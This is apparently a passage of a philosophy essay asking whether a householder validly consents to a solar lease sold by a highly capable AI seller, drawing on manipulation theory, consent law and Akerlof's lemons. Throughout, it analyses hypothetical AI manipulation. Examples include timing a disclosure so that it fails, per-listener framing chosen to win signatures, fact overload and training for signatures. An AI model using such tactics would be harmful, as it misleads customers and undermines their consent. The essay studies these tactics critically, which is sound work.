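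People expect less candour from sellers than from doctors. A buyer who hears eight reasons to sign a lease does not usually infer that there are no reasons against it. Leaving out the reasons against can therefore be deceptive when a doctor does it but fair when a salesman does. This accounts for ordinary sales talk, but it also allows sellers to withhold more in markets where buyers have learned to expect little. A defender of the view could reply that disclosure laws raise buyers' expectations. A seller's manner can also raise them. If an AI system answers questions patiently and at length, as an adviser would, the householder may reasonably expect an adviser's candour, and leaving out the reasons against the lease would then mislead them.

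It is less clear whether a persuader must disclose conclusions that only it could have drawn. Suppose the system calculates that the panels will probably save this household $22,000 over the fifteen years, against payments of $26,600. That estimate is highly relevant, and a householder who has been discussing savings with the system would reasonably expect to hear it. Under Millum and Bromwich's test, the seller must disclose it.

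But the seller could avoid this duty by never doing the calculation. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who negligently fails to learn of a risk breaches a professional duty but does not control the participant's decision, because she knows no more than the participant does. Dougherty's standard is better here because it covers what the persuader could reasonably be expected to know. A system that can predict how a stranger will react to a sentence about power cuts can reasonably be expected to add up the payments. On this standard, a persuader that reasons better has to disclose more, just as the researcher in 2000 had to disclose more than the one in 1900.

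This must have limits. We generally let people profit from what they work out, and a geologist who concludes that there is copper under a field does not obviously have to tell the farmer before making an offer. It is more reasonable to require sellers to share conclusions about their own product, such as what the lease will cost this household, than to require them to share a forecast that panels will be cheaper next year.

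Whether the seller must disclose the system's conclusions about the listener is a harder question still. The system has predicted that this householder will respond to a mention of power cuts, and the householder might well want to know that. But buyers don't usually expect sellers to explain their tactics, so the seller can probably keep quiet under Millum and Bromwich's test. The duties Dougherty describes might require more disclosure, depending on what buyers can reasonably demand.

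Fair dealing also covers how the persuader discloses information. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish might as well have said nothing. They apply the same reasoning to researchers who use jargon, or who use a method of explanation they know doesn't work when they could use a better one. The test therefore depends partly on the listener's understanding again. The better a persuader can predict what the listener will misunderstand, the less it can defend itself by pointing out that it stated the facts.

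### The verdict on the solar lease

The householder knew they were signing a lease, knew how to refuse, and had heard the terms. Millum and Bromwich would probably consider this enough understanding, because the total follows from the terms but is not one of them. A householder who thought the payments would stay flat would be more like the patient who pictured the wrong needle. Dougherty would want the householder to have a reasonable idea of the main costs, and might or might not accept an estimate that was $5,000 too low.

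The seller was truthful. It chose its messages for their predicted effect, but human sellers try to do that too, and on this view doing so is not unfair in itself. On the facts given, the consent is therefore valid, even if the seller manufactured it.

The verdict would change if the system had predicted that the householder would get the total wrong, and had mentioned the rise when they were least likely to take it in. It would then have disclosed the rise in a way it expected to fail, and the consent would be invalid if the householder would have refused the lease on seeing the correct total. The householder could not discover this by rereading the chat, because every sentence in it is true. They would need the company's records of what the system predicted and why it mentioned the rise when it did.

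## The view that manipulation is what spoils consent

On the manipulation view, the company's records matter because they would show how the seller's messages influenced the householder. If the messages bypassed or misused the householder's reasoning, the consent is defective, even if the seller breached no duty of disclosure.

Medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports much less agreement about which influences are manipulative. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear about survival. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, but the entry argues that this doesn't make it harmless to pick the one that favours surgery. It compares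 the surgeon to a man on a crowded subway car, who can't avoid bumping into people but may not use this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, a solar seller has to start with some fact, but that doesn't justify starting with whichever one will get the signature.

### Why manipulation would matter to consent

Someone who consents is exercising a right of their own, and a manipulator takes over part of that exercise. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends, rather than switching it off. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a similar argument from autonomy and adds one from welfare: manipulation replaces the choices of people who usually know their own situation best with those of less informed outsiders. The welfare argument weakens as the persuader becomes better informed. An AI seller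 with access to the household's bills and the local weather records might know more than the householder about what the panels would save.

Some philosophers doubt the connection between manipulation and autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulators do not take away anyone's choice, since they usually rely on the person to choose, and that much manipulation is benign, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If Gibert is right, the manipulation view adds little to the fair-dealing view, and a critic of the lease would have to identify a lie, a threat or a breach of duty.

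The view also needs a threshold. A seller who compliments the householder's kitchen may be manipulating them slightly, but few people would cancel a lease over it. A natural threshold is that manipulation invalidates consent only if the person would otherwise have refused.

### Rival definitions

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would clearly be manipulation of this kind if it worked as well as people imagine, since a message that nobody noticed could make them buy a drink. But most manipulation doesn't bypass reason. Someone who makes a friend feel guilty about refusing a favour gives the friend something to think about, and the friend does think about it. We could widen the definition to include all non-rational influence, but then it would also cover dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

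Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily notice. This fits the survival-rate example, because patients don't notice the wording changing their minds. It does not fit guilt trips, nagging or peer pressure, where the target usually knows what is happening. Radim Belohrad, in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulators hide their intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is not hiding anything.

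Robert Noggle's account can explain manipulation that its target notices. In 1996 he proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. A guilt trip is therefore manipulative if the guilt is excessive, even if the target sees through it. Attention falls short if it goes to something less relevant, so a persuader can manipulate people without giving them any false beliefs. For example, a seller might keep a householder thinking about rare power cuts so that he overlooks the annual price rise.

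Nagging is still a problem for this version. A parent nagged into buying a child a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The parent's mistake is to act against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia.

Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by the persuader's carelessness. Suppose a company tests thousands of messages and keeps the ones that produce the most signatures, without checking whether they give anyone a reason to sign. One of them says, truthfully, that the householder's roof faces south. A householder who signs for that reason has made no mistake, so this is not manipulation on Noggle's account. Klenk would still call it manipulation, because the company did not care whether the message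 revealed a reason. His definition is easier to apply to AI sellers, since the carelessness can be the designer's. But carelessness explains what the company did wrong better than it explains why the consent would be invalid, since the householder still acted on a good reason.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who published a book on manipulation in 2025, focuses on whether people get the chance to choose reflectively. The careless company leaves the householder that chance if it sends the full terms and waits a month for an answer. A solar enthusiast who demands a signature within a minute denies it, even if they give only good reasons.

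Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against some forms of it. The EU already bans certain manipulative AI techniques, though philosophers still disagree about what manipulation is. In 2026 the Journal of Practical Ethics announced a debate between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation has no defining feature, only a cluster of typical ones.

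### Accounts written for AI systems

Philosophers mostly wrote these definitions with human manipulators in mind. It is controversial whether AI systems have intentions at all, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, try to describe manipulation without assuming that they have minds like ours. They use four concepts:

- **Incentives:** influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. A solar seller has such an incentive if its makers train it to get signatures.
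- **Intent:** people can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off, on some account of what that means.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine incentive, intent, covertness and harm into a single definition, because each has problems. A system can have an incentive without acting on it. Requiring intent excludes accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tries once at random during training, but researchers do not agree on how to measure intent. Covertness is hard to measure by asking people whether a system changed their behaviour, because the question may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, researchers have to decide how the person would have changed without the system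 and whether the difference is bad. But if they ignore harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation, they include software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed and colleagues classify the mechanisms through which AI systems persuade. They claim that one category, deception and lack of transparency, always circumvents rational decision-making. This category includes pretending to be human. The claim is plausible for lies but too strong for a lack of transparency, since a customer can judge whether power cuts are a good reason to sign without knowing why the salesman mentioned them. The classification is more useful as a guide to what to look for, because an auditor can check whether a system pretended to be human without deciding what it intended.

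### Whether the listener would endorse the result

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) focuses on how persuasion affects the listener and argues that AI systems should meet stricter standards than people. We tolerate a car manufacturer that advertises its safety award without mentioning a rival's more credible one, partly because people have roughly equal abilities, which limits how far they can exploit each other by choosing which truths to tell. That limit may not hold when the persuader is much more capable than the listener.

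For choices, his test has five steps:

1. Identify what the listener would choose if the persuader said nothing.
2. Identify what the persuader's statement tends to make them choose instead.
3. Imagine the listener in "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have received all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is.
4. Ask how they would rank the two options from that position, as choices for themselves in their actual circumstances.
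5. If they would rank the option from step 2 below the one from step 1, the statement is manipulative.

The ranking is for their actual circumstances because better-informed people sometimes have different reasons to act. A fully informed householder would not need a second quote, but might still think that their less informed self should get one.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney wants experimenters to be able to approximate them. The listener receives records but may misunderstand them or reason badly. A test based on what a perfectly rational person would choose would require controversial judgements about rationality and values.

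Tarsney's test for deception is similar but concerns beliefs. Suppose the householder initially gives the lease a 30% chance of saving money, but would give it a 50% chance in semi-ideal conditions. A conversation that raises their estimate to 60% is not deceptive, because it brings the estimate closer to 50%. One that raises it to 90% is deceptive, because the estimate ends up 40 percentage points away instead of 20.

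The earlier estimate for the lease was $22,000 in savings against $26,600 in payments, and this example assumes that the householder would have signed nothing without the chat. Given the contract, the relevant records and a few free evenings, they would probably work out that they stood to lose about $4,600. Unless they cared enough about clean energy to pay that much for it, they would think signing was worse than not signing. Under the test for manipulation, the messages would then be manipulative, provided that they tended to have this effect. But if the panels were likely to save $30,000, the householder would probably endorse signing, and the same messages would pass the test even though the total was mistaken.

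Tarsney's test would not count a subliminal message as manipulative if it made the householder sign a lease that they would endorse on reflection, but it would be strange to say that the householder had given informed consent. Tarsney defends his focus on outcomes by pointing out that people also skip deliberation when they rely on a trustworthy system. Focusing on outcomes makes sense for regulating AI systems, where the aim is to prevent bad effects, but less sense for judging consent.

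The test also works better for gaps in information than for gaps in reasoning ability. In semi-ideal conditions, the householder has more information and time but reasons no better. If the lease were so complicated that they would misjudge it even then, a seller could exploit their error and still pass the test.

To apply the test properly, researchers would have to compare the choices many people make without the system, after exposure to it, and in something close to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model.

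### Whether too many facts can manipulate

An AI system that persuades people by giving them many relevant facts looks like a rational persuader on most of these definitions. The facts engage the listener's reasoning, are presented openly, and may all be true. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that models whose answers contained more facts were more persuasive.

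The argument that this can be manipulation starts from the listener's limited ability to check the reasons. Suppose the solar seller makes forty true statements in fourteen minutes, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take two hours, so the householder can check any one of them but not all forty before the chat ends. They may instead reason that a lease with so many points in its favour must be a good one.

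That inference can be a mistake even if every statement is true. Suppose a good lease has sixty points in its favour and a bad one has forty-five. A seller that always gives forty will give the same number for both, so the householder can't tell from the number which lease they have been offered. If they sign because of the number, the seller has influenced them through a mistake, as Noggle's definition requires. The points themselves may still be good evidence, and a householder who signs because of their content has not made this mistake.

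*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) helps explain how a listener could be at a disadvantage even when all the facts are public. Wojtowicz models a persuader looking for a selection of facts that will raise the listener's confidence in a claim above some threshold. He proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is quick to check whether a given selection works, but no known method can always find one quickly. For example, there are about 77 million ways to choose eight statements from forty. A householder can therefore follow a persuasive case that they could never have constructed, and may be equally unable to construct the best case against it.

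The proof concerns worst cases, and Wojtowicz acknowledges that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. The difficulty also applies to AI systems, although a more capable one may search better. The listener in his model updates their beliefs on the facts they hear without considering why the persuader picked them. A buyer who remembered that sellers choose favourable facts would be harder to persuade.

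The main reply is that giving people many reasons is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that they don't want them. This is excessive but does not seem manipulative. People also rely on lawyers and reference books for far more claims than they could check. A limit on the number of facts would force the seller to leave some out, which might give it even more control over what the householder hears. A householder who feels overwhelmed can also close the chat and ask somebody else.

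I think the reply is right that giving someone a large number of facts is not manipulative in itself. The forty points in favour of the lease would be hard to object to if the seller presented the case against it equally carefully and gave the householder a month to check everything. The reply is less convincing when the seller succeeds because the householder cannot check what it says. As with the technical detail in Montgomery, too much information can prevent understanding, and a persuader that relies on this is no longer just offering reasons.

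An experimenter could test this by giving two groups of householders the same forty facts, one in a fourteen-minute chat and the other on paper with a week to check them. If many more people signed after the chat, that would be some evidence that overload was responsible, though the chat might also have been more engaging, or the other group's enthusiasm might have faded during the week. If the signing rates were similar, the objection to volume would be much weaker. The selection of facts might still be one-sided, but that would be a separate problem.

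### The verdict on the solar lease

The definitions give different verdicts on the lease:

| What makes influence manipulative | Whether the seller manipulated the householder |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Probably not, because the householder could think about each message |
| Hidden influence | Probably, because the householder could not easily discover how the system chose its messages |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Yes, if the messages worked by causing a mistake, such as the wrong total |
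| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Probably, unless the system or its designers also checked that the messages gave good reasons |
| Denying reflective choice (Sunstein) | Unclear, because fourteen minutes is short for a fifteen-year commitment but nothing shows that the seller rushed the householder |
| Leading to a choice the listener would not endorse (Tarsney) | Probably, if the lease is likely to lose money |

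Noggle's definition is the most useful for judging consent because it connects the seller's influence to a defect in the householder's decision. If the householder got the total wrong because of how the system presented the annual rise, and would have refused at the correct total, their consent is invalid. If they made the mistake on their own, it does not show manipulation, although it would still count against their consent under the understanding view.

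The facts given do not show which of these happened. But on the 2025 definition, it may not matter whether the system predicted the mistake. If a company trained its system only to get signatures, the system could end up reliably misleading people about the total without anyone planning it. On the fair-dealing view, we would then have to ask what the company should have known, while on the manipulation view we could already call the consent invalid.

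## The view that a large enough gap defeats consent by itself

If the householder had worked out the right total, the company had dealt fairly, and none of the messages had caused a mistake, the lease would be valid under the other three views. Under the gap view, it might still be invalid simply because the system was so much better at predicting and steering the householder than the householder was at resisting.

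Courts consider the relationship between two parties as well as what one said to the other. Their doctrines on such relationships are the closest the law comes to the view that a large enough gap defeats consent by itself, although each doctrine requires something more than a gap.

### Undue influence

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals about family homes and business debts. In seven of them, a wife had signed a charge over her share of the home to secure the debts of her husband or his company. The bank was trying to enforce the charge, and she said her husband had used undue influence to get her signature. In the leading opinion, Lord Nicholls said the central question was "how the intention was produced", a phrase he took from an 1807 judgment.

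Unlawful threats are one improper way to obtain consent. But undue influence can also occur without overt pressure, when one person has gained ascendancy over another and takes unfair advantage of it. In Bainbrigge v Browne (1881), a father short of money got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance against his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but inferred it because the children were still under their father's control and seemed to know nothing about business, and the father never came to court to explain himself.

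Normally, the person who alleges undue influence has to prove it. The burden of producing evidence shifts to the other party if that person shows that the transaction calls for an explanation and that they either trusted the other party or were under that party's ascendancy. For some relationships, including solicitor and client, trustee and beneficiary, and doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence and does not let the stronger party deny it, but it does not presume that the stronger party misused it. Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it treated every Christmas present from a child to a parent as suspect. So even in these relationships, inequality does not by itself void an agreement, though it gives the court a reason to ask for an explanation when the agreement looks odd.

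The doctrine also differs from the understanding view. Lord Nicholls said that someone may fully understand a transaction, such as a large gift, and still be acting under another person's undue influence. Independent advice, such as a solicitor's explanation of a mortgage, therefore may not free a client from her husband's influence. Whether it does depends on the facts. According to the Estates Gazette, the solicitor's ordinary duty after Etridge is to try to make sure the wife understands the transaction, and he does not have to satisfy himself that nobody has unduly influenced her.

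Counsel for the wives called this system a charade. The Lords accepted that some wives would still sign under improper influence, and that only a ban on such guarantees could prevent it. But they thought a ban would do too much harm, because many small businesses borrow against the owner's home. Any rule that voided agreements between unequal parties would do similar harm.

### Special disadvantage and improvident bargains

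The High Court of Australia considered a wider gap in Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio (1983). The reference site Australian Contract Law sets out the facts in *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*. Mr and Mrs Amadio were 76 and 71, had little formal education, and had come from Italy more than forty years earlier. Their son's company was insolvent, although he still lived lavishly. He asked them to guarantee its debts and told them the guarantee was for about $50,000 and would last six months. The bank's manager brought the papers to their home. He told them the guarantee was not limited to six months but explained nothing else. The document made the couple liable for everything the company owed, and the bank later claimed about $240,000.

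A majority of the court released them. Justice Deane said that courts could intervene if one party's special disability left no reasonable degree of equality between the two sides, and this was evident enough to the stronger party to make accepting the agreement unfair. The stronger party then had to show that the transaction was "fair, just and reasonable". Justice Mason added that it was enough for the bank to know facts that would have made a reasonable person suspect the disadvantage. Chief Justice Gibbs also released the couple, but only because the bank had failed to disclose unusual arrangements with their son. He said that meeting on unequal terms was not a sufficient reason for a court to intervene.

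Later decisions tend to describe the doctrine as a protection against exploitation, victimisation or predation. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson (2025) argue in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* that this is narrower than Amadio requires, and that a stronger party who knows enough about the other's special disadvantage should also answer for carelessly failing to take reasonable steps to avoid exploiting it. This would matter for a company that never checked how its AI seller was getting signatures, which may be careless without preying on anyone.

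The requirement that a disadvantage be "special" could still be an obstacle. The High Court of Australia has quoted the observation that in the vast majority of commercial transactions neither side is likely to be at a special disadvantage. The Amadios were worse placed than most bank customers, but a householder facing a very capable AI seller may be no worse placed than its other customers. If the system outmatched nearly every customer, a doctrine designed for unusually vulnerable people would have to either cover almost everybody or leave the problem unaddressed.

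Canadian law comes closer to covering ordinary people. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber, whose standard contract sent all disputes to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process cost US$14,500 in fees, which was close to his annual income, and the contract did not mention them. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), held that the clause was unconscionable and therefore invalid. The majority's test has two parts:

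- **Unequal bargaining power:** one party cannot adequately protect its own interests when making the contract. It may be desperate, like a ship's captain who needs rescue at sea, or there may be a "cognitive asymmetry", in which only the other party can appreciate what the terms really mean.
- **An improvident bargain:** the terms unduly favour the stronger party or unduly disadvantage the weaker one, judged at the time they made the contract.

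The majority reasoned that the stronger party need not have done anything wrong, because inadvertent exploitation disadvantages the weaker party as much as deliberate exploitation does. This departs from the fair-dealing view but does not adopt the gap view, because a good bargain remains valid however unequal the parties were.

Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but his reason was that it denied Heller access to justice. He objected that the majority had expanded unconscionability without giving courts meaningful guidance on its limits. His objection would apply more strongly to a rule based on inequality alone, because the Canadian test also requires a bad bargain, which keeps it from covering every contract between a large company and a customer.

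### Fiduciary duties and domination

Some gaps are permanent, and voiding every agreement across them would leave the weaker party without help. The law often limits how the stronger party may use its advantage instead. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a solicitor, must put the other person's interests first, which makes it reasonable to delegate decisions to the fiduciary.

If the solar seller were a fiduciary, it could not recommend a lease it expected to lose the householder money. This would make the gap much less dangerous, though it would also make the seller more like an adviser. The seller would still need supervision, because someone has to be able to tell when it is breaking its duty.

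The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives another reason not to rely on the stronger party's goodwill. As Rost explains it, Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one person dominates another if they have uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's life, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably but is not free, because that comfort depends on the master's mood. Similarly, if an AI seller could get the householder to sign almost anything, the householder would be relying on its restraint even if it only ever offered good leases.

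Persuasion does not obviously count as interference, however. The householder can close the chat and buy from someone else, but the slave cannot leave the master. And even if a relationship is objectionable because one party dominates the other, it does not follow that every agreement within it is void. An employee in a town with one employer may be dominated by the boss and still validly agree to lend him an umbrella.

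### The prediction argument

The strongest case for the gap view is that agreement can be poor evidence of what the weaker party wants. *Consent across power differentials*, a short online essay, asks how someone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a great deal of control, since they can manipulate any sign of those wishes, even inadvertently. The essay's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. Even if she cares only about what the child wants, she learns little by asking if she knows that mentioning the ducks will make the child ask for the park and mentioning the paints will make the child ask to stay at home.

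In a small example with adults, a presenter can describe the same offer in two truthful ways, A and B, and the listeners fall into four groups.

| Share of listeners | After hearing A | After hearing B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agree | Agree |
| 40% | Agree | Refuse |
| 10% | Refuse | Agree |
| 20% | Refuse | Refuse |

If everybody hears A, 70% agree, and if everybody hears B, 40% agree. A presenter that can tell which group each listener belongs to can get 80% to agree by giving A to the 40% who agree only after hearing A, and B to the 10% who agree only after hearing B. Reversing those choices would get only 30%. The presenter's choice between A and B therefore determines the answer for half the listeners and makes no difference for the rest.

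Prediction is only partly responsible for this. Any seller who tried both presentations on a few hundred people would learn to use A, and prediction adds only 10 percentage points to the agreement rate. But it does make a signature weaker evidence. Under B, a quarter of the people who agree would have refused the other presentation. When the presenter chooses for each person, 50 of the 80 who agree would have refused the other one.

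A presenter with more presentations to choose from could win over more people. Suppose each truthful presentation has an independent 10% chance of persuading a particular listener. The chance that at least one of twenty would work is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real presentations are less independent than this, since someone who rents their home will turn down a solar lease however the seller describes it. But with enough versions and good enough predictions of which would work, a presenter could get nearly any answer from people who could reasonably go either way.

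This is a problem for consent because the person who gives it is supposed to have the power to refuse. If the presenter can choose which answer it will get, the listener's answer no longer works as a check on the presenter, even if the listener means it.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Every request has some framing. If the presenter chose the framing for each listener by flipping a coin, 55% would agree, and the coin would decide the answer for the same half of the listeners. Nobody would conclude that these people can't give valid consent. Dependence on the presentation is therefore not enough to defeat consent, because otherwise very little consent would be valid.

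A defender can reply that a coin has no stake in the result, whereas the presenter picks the version that gets what it wants. This is a good point, but it places the fault in how the presenter uses its ability rather than in the ability itself, and the fair-dealing and manipulation views already cover that. The babysitter is a better example for the defender, because she isn't trying to get anything. She can't stop knowing what the child will say, so she knows the result of whatever she chooses to mention. But even she could avoid this by deciding what to say before finding out what this child likes, or by asking someone else to put the question.

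It also matters why people respond differently. Suppose A includes the fact that the lease can pass to a buyer if the householder sells, and B leaves it out. People who plan to move may agree only after hearing A, with good reason, and their consent under A is better informed than their refusal under B. If A and B contained the same facts in a different order, the result would be much harder to defend. The percentages are the same in both cases, so they measure the presenter's control but not whether listeners are responding to the merits of the offer.

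Parents and doctors predict people's responses too. Parents are a weak counterexample because they usually decide for small children rather than rely on their consent, but doctors do rely on their patients' consent. An experienced surgeon may have a good idea of which sentence will reassure a nervous patient, while a newly qualified one may have none. If the ability to predict defeated consent, patients could give valid consent to the new surgeon more easily than to the experienced one.

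The defender's best answer is that the surgeon has limited control over the patient's decision. Most patients would accept or refuse most operations however the surgeon described them. If a surgeon could get any patient to accept any operation, a signature would not be enough for consent, even from a patient who understood everything. This suggests measuring the gap by how much control the stronger party has over the answer, not by how much cleverer it is. In the example, the presenter could produce any rate of agreement from 30% to 80%, a range of 50 percentage points. By this measure, a persuader with that range would threaten consent even if it were dull, while a range of only two points would be no threat however brilliant the persuader was.

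This measure gives the gap view a threshold but takes away some of its simplicity. The 30% who would agree to either presentation are just as predictable as everyone else, yet the presenter did not determine their answers. It would be strange to void their consent because other people are easier to steer. The prediction argument shows that the presenter can't treat a signature as good evidence of consent, but it doesn't show that nobody consented.

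### Ways to keep agreement meaningful

One response is to take the choice of presentation away from the stronger party. A regulator could write a standard description of solar leases and require sellers to get agreement on that basis before saying anything else. This would stop sellers from choosing a version for each person. The description would still not be neutral, because the regulator would have to choose between something like A and something like B, and that choice might change the agreement rate by 30 percentage points. Giving everyone both versions would help, but someone would have to decide which comes first. The advantage of a standard version is that whoever chose it did so without knowing the listener and, ideally, without a stake in whether they sign.

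Another response is for the stronger party to work out what the weaker party would want if the two were equals. It could build as accurate a model of the householder as possible, give the model enough knowledge and ability to bargain as an equal, and offer the householder whatever terms it and the model would agree on. This resembles Tarsney's test of what a listener would endorse in better conditions, except that the imagined householder also reasons better. The method could be a good guide to a fair offer, but it cannot replace the householder's own agreement. If a patient refuses surgery, the surgeon may not operate on the grounds that a cleverer version of the patient would have accepted. The householder also has no way to check the model, so they would have to trust the party whose advantage caused the problem.

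There may also be no fact about what the person really wants for the model to find. *Consent across power differentials* raises the possibility that wishes are not real enough to be what we ought to respect. Someone who agrees after A and refuses after B may have no settled preference about the lease independent of how the seller describes it. If so, it is a mistake to ask which answer is really theirs, and the stronger party needs some other guide, such as the person's interests or a longer conversation that gives their view time to settle.

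The same essay argues that a single moment of agreement is too simple a model of consent, because people need room to change their minds and to notice things they could not have anticipated. This is probably the most useful reply for leases. Suppose that everyone who signed in the example could cancel within a month. If half of the 50 in every hundred listeners whose answers the presenter had settled came across the other presentation in that time and cancelled, the rate of agreement would fall from 80% to 55%, and a larger share of the remaining signatures would come from people who would have agreed anyway.

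Cancellation works less well if the seller can also predict who will have doubts and send them a reassuring message on day 29. It works best when other people can reach the householder during that month and the seller cannot. It works only for things people can undo, such as a lease.

The essay's tentative answer is to remove the inequality as far as possible and make decisions jointly. This suits relationships where the inequality serves no good purpose, but a parent who gave up every advantage over a toddler would be neglecting the child. In a sale, the householder could instead bring their own AI adviser. Experiments on AI negotiators of unequal ability give some evidence of how well that would work.

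### Whether legitimacy assumes comparable minds

Rost makes a similar argument about governments. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, assumes it sincerely tries to do its job, and tests the arrangement on legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limits on scope and resilience. He finds structural failures in four of these. Better institutions might deal with two of them, for example by having several systems check one another or an independent body enforce the limits of the mandate. He thinks the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, would require new political theory.

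The legitimacy problem depends on the difference between opaque reasoning, which is hidden from people, and incomprehensible reasoning, which they could not follow even with complete access. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosing the method could have fixed this opacity. If the reasoning behind a decision is incomprehensible, however, citizens cannot judge whether they could accept it, which the philosopher John Rawls thought legitimate power required.

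People who cannot follow an authority's reasoning might still judge it by its record. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But Rost points out that a far more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess it. This is the prediction argument applied to a government's track record instead of a listener's agreement.

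An obvious objection is that Rost takes his tests from theories that require citizens to understand and contest power, then applies them to a system he has defined as beyond their understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but the way he defines the system may still guarantee the worst result. Rost would say that he meant to expose that assumption.

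Much of this does not apply to a solar lease, because the householder can check the terms and walk away. But Rost's point that several safeguards can fail together still applies. Reading the contract, asking questions and cancelling within a month all depend on the householder noticing that something is wrong. A seller that could predict what the householder would notice could weaken all three at once.

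### The verdict on the solar lease

On the strictest version of the gap view, the consent is invalid if the system was capable enough, whatever the company disclosed. That is hard to accept if the householder would have signed after any honest presentation. The facts given do not show whether the system could also have persuaded this householder to refuse.

Courts applying these legal doctrines would probably uphold the lease. A fourteen-minute chat with a seller does not ordinarily create the kind of trust that undue influence requires, though a system that presented itself as the householder's adviser might come closer. An ordinary competent adult does not have the kind of special disadvantage that helped the Amadios. The householder has a better argument under Canadian law, but would have to show that the lease was improvident and that they could not have been expected to understand its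 cost. The company could point out that, unlike Uber, it had stated every figure that mattered.

A more moderate gap view would borrow the law's shift in the burden of proof. When a seller can predict its customers far better than they can predict it, a signature would create no presumption of consent, and the company would have to show that the terms were fair or that the householder would have signed anyway. It would struggle to show that the terms were fair if, as estimated earlier, the householder would save $22,000 and pay $26,600. To show that the householder would have signed anyway, it could compare its system's signing rate with the rate among randomly chosen customers shown one fixed presentation, though similar rates would not prove that this particular householder would have signed.

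## What markets assume about buyers, and what happens when sellers reason better

Most sales between unequal parties never reach a court. Economists' standard reason not to worry about them is that people trade voluntarily only if each side expects to gain. If an owner would sell a car for anything over $1,000 and a buyer would pay up to $1,500, both gain at any price in between. Nobody else has to decide whether the price is fair, because either party can refuse the deal.

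The argument does not require the two sides to be equal. A buyer can know far less about cars than the seller and still gain, as long as the buyer is roughly right about what this car is worth to them and is free to refuse it. The seller also has to know what they are giving up. These conditions are close to what the understanding view requires, although a buyer who follows a reliable friend's advice could value a car correctly without understanding much about it.

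### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"*, by the economist George Akerlof (1970), is the best-known analysis of what happens when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose that the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. Every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer, so ideally they would all be sold. But only the owners know how good their cars are, so all the cars sell at the same price.

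At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars that are worth $1,000 or less to them. These are worth $500 to their owners on average, and therefore $750 to a buyer. Buyers who realise this won't pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car still on offer is worth only $562.50 to a buyer. At any price up to $2,000, the average car is worth three-quarters of the price to a buyer, and at higher prices even less. So no cars sell, although buyers value nearly all of them more than their owners do.

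The problem is that the owners know more than the buyers, not that the buyers are ignorant. If the owners knew no more than the buyers, they would value each car at the average of $1,000, buyers would value it at $1,500, and the cars would sell.

Whether the market collapses also depends on the share of lemons, cars that often break down. Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, gives an example in which good cars are worth $1,600 to their owners and $2,000 to buyers, while lemons are worth $800 and $1,000. If 40% of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough to keep the good ones on sale. If half are lemons, the average falls to $1,500 and the owners of good cars withdraw. Lemons still sell for between $800 and $1,000, to buyers who know what they are getting.

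In these examples, buyers protect themselves by recognising that they know less than the seller. They miss out on good cars, but they do not overpay on average. A naive buyer who assumed that the cars on sale in Akerlof's market were typical of all cars would expect one worth $1,500, pay $1,000, and get one worth $750 on average. Enough buyers like this would keep the market busy, so a large number of willing customers does not show that the customers are gaining.

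### How buyers can bring out the facts

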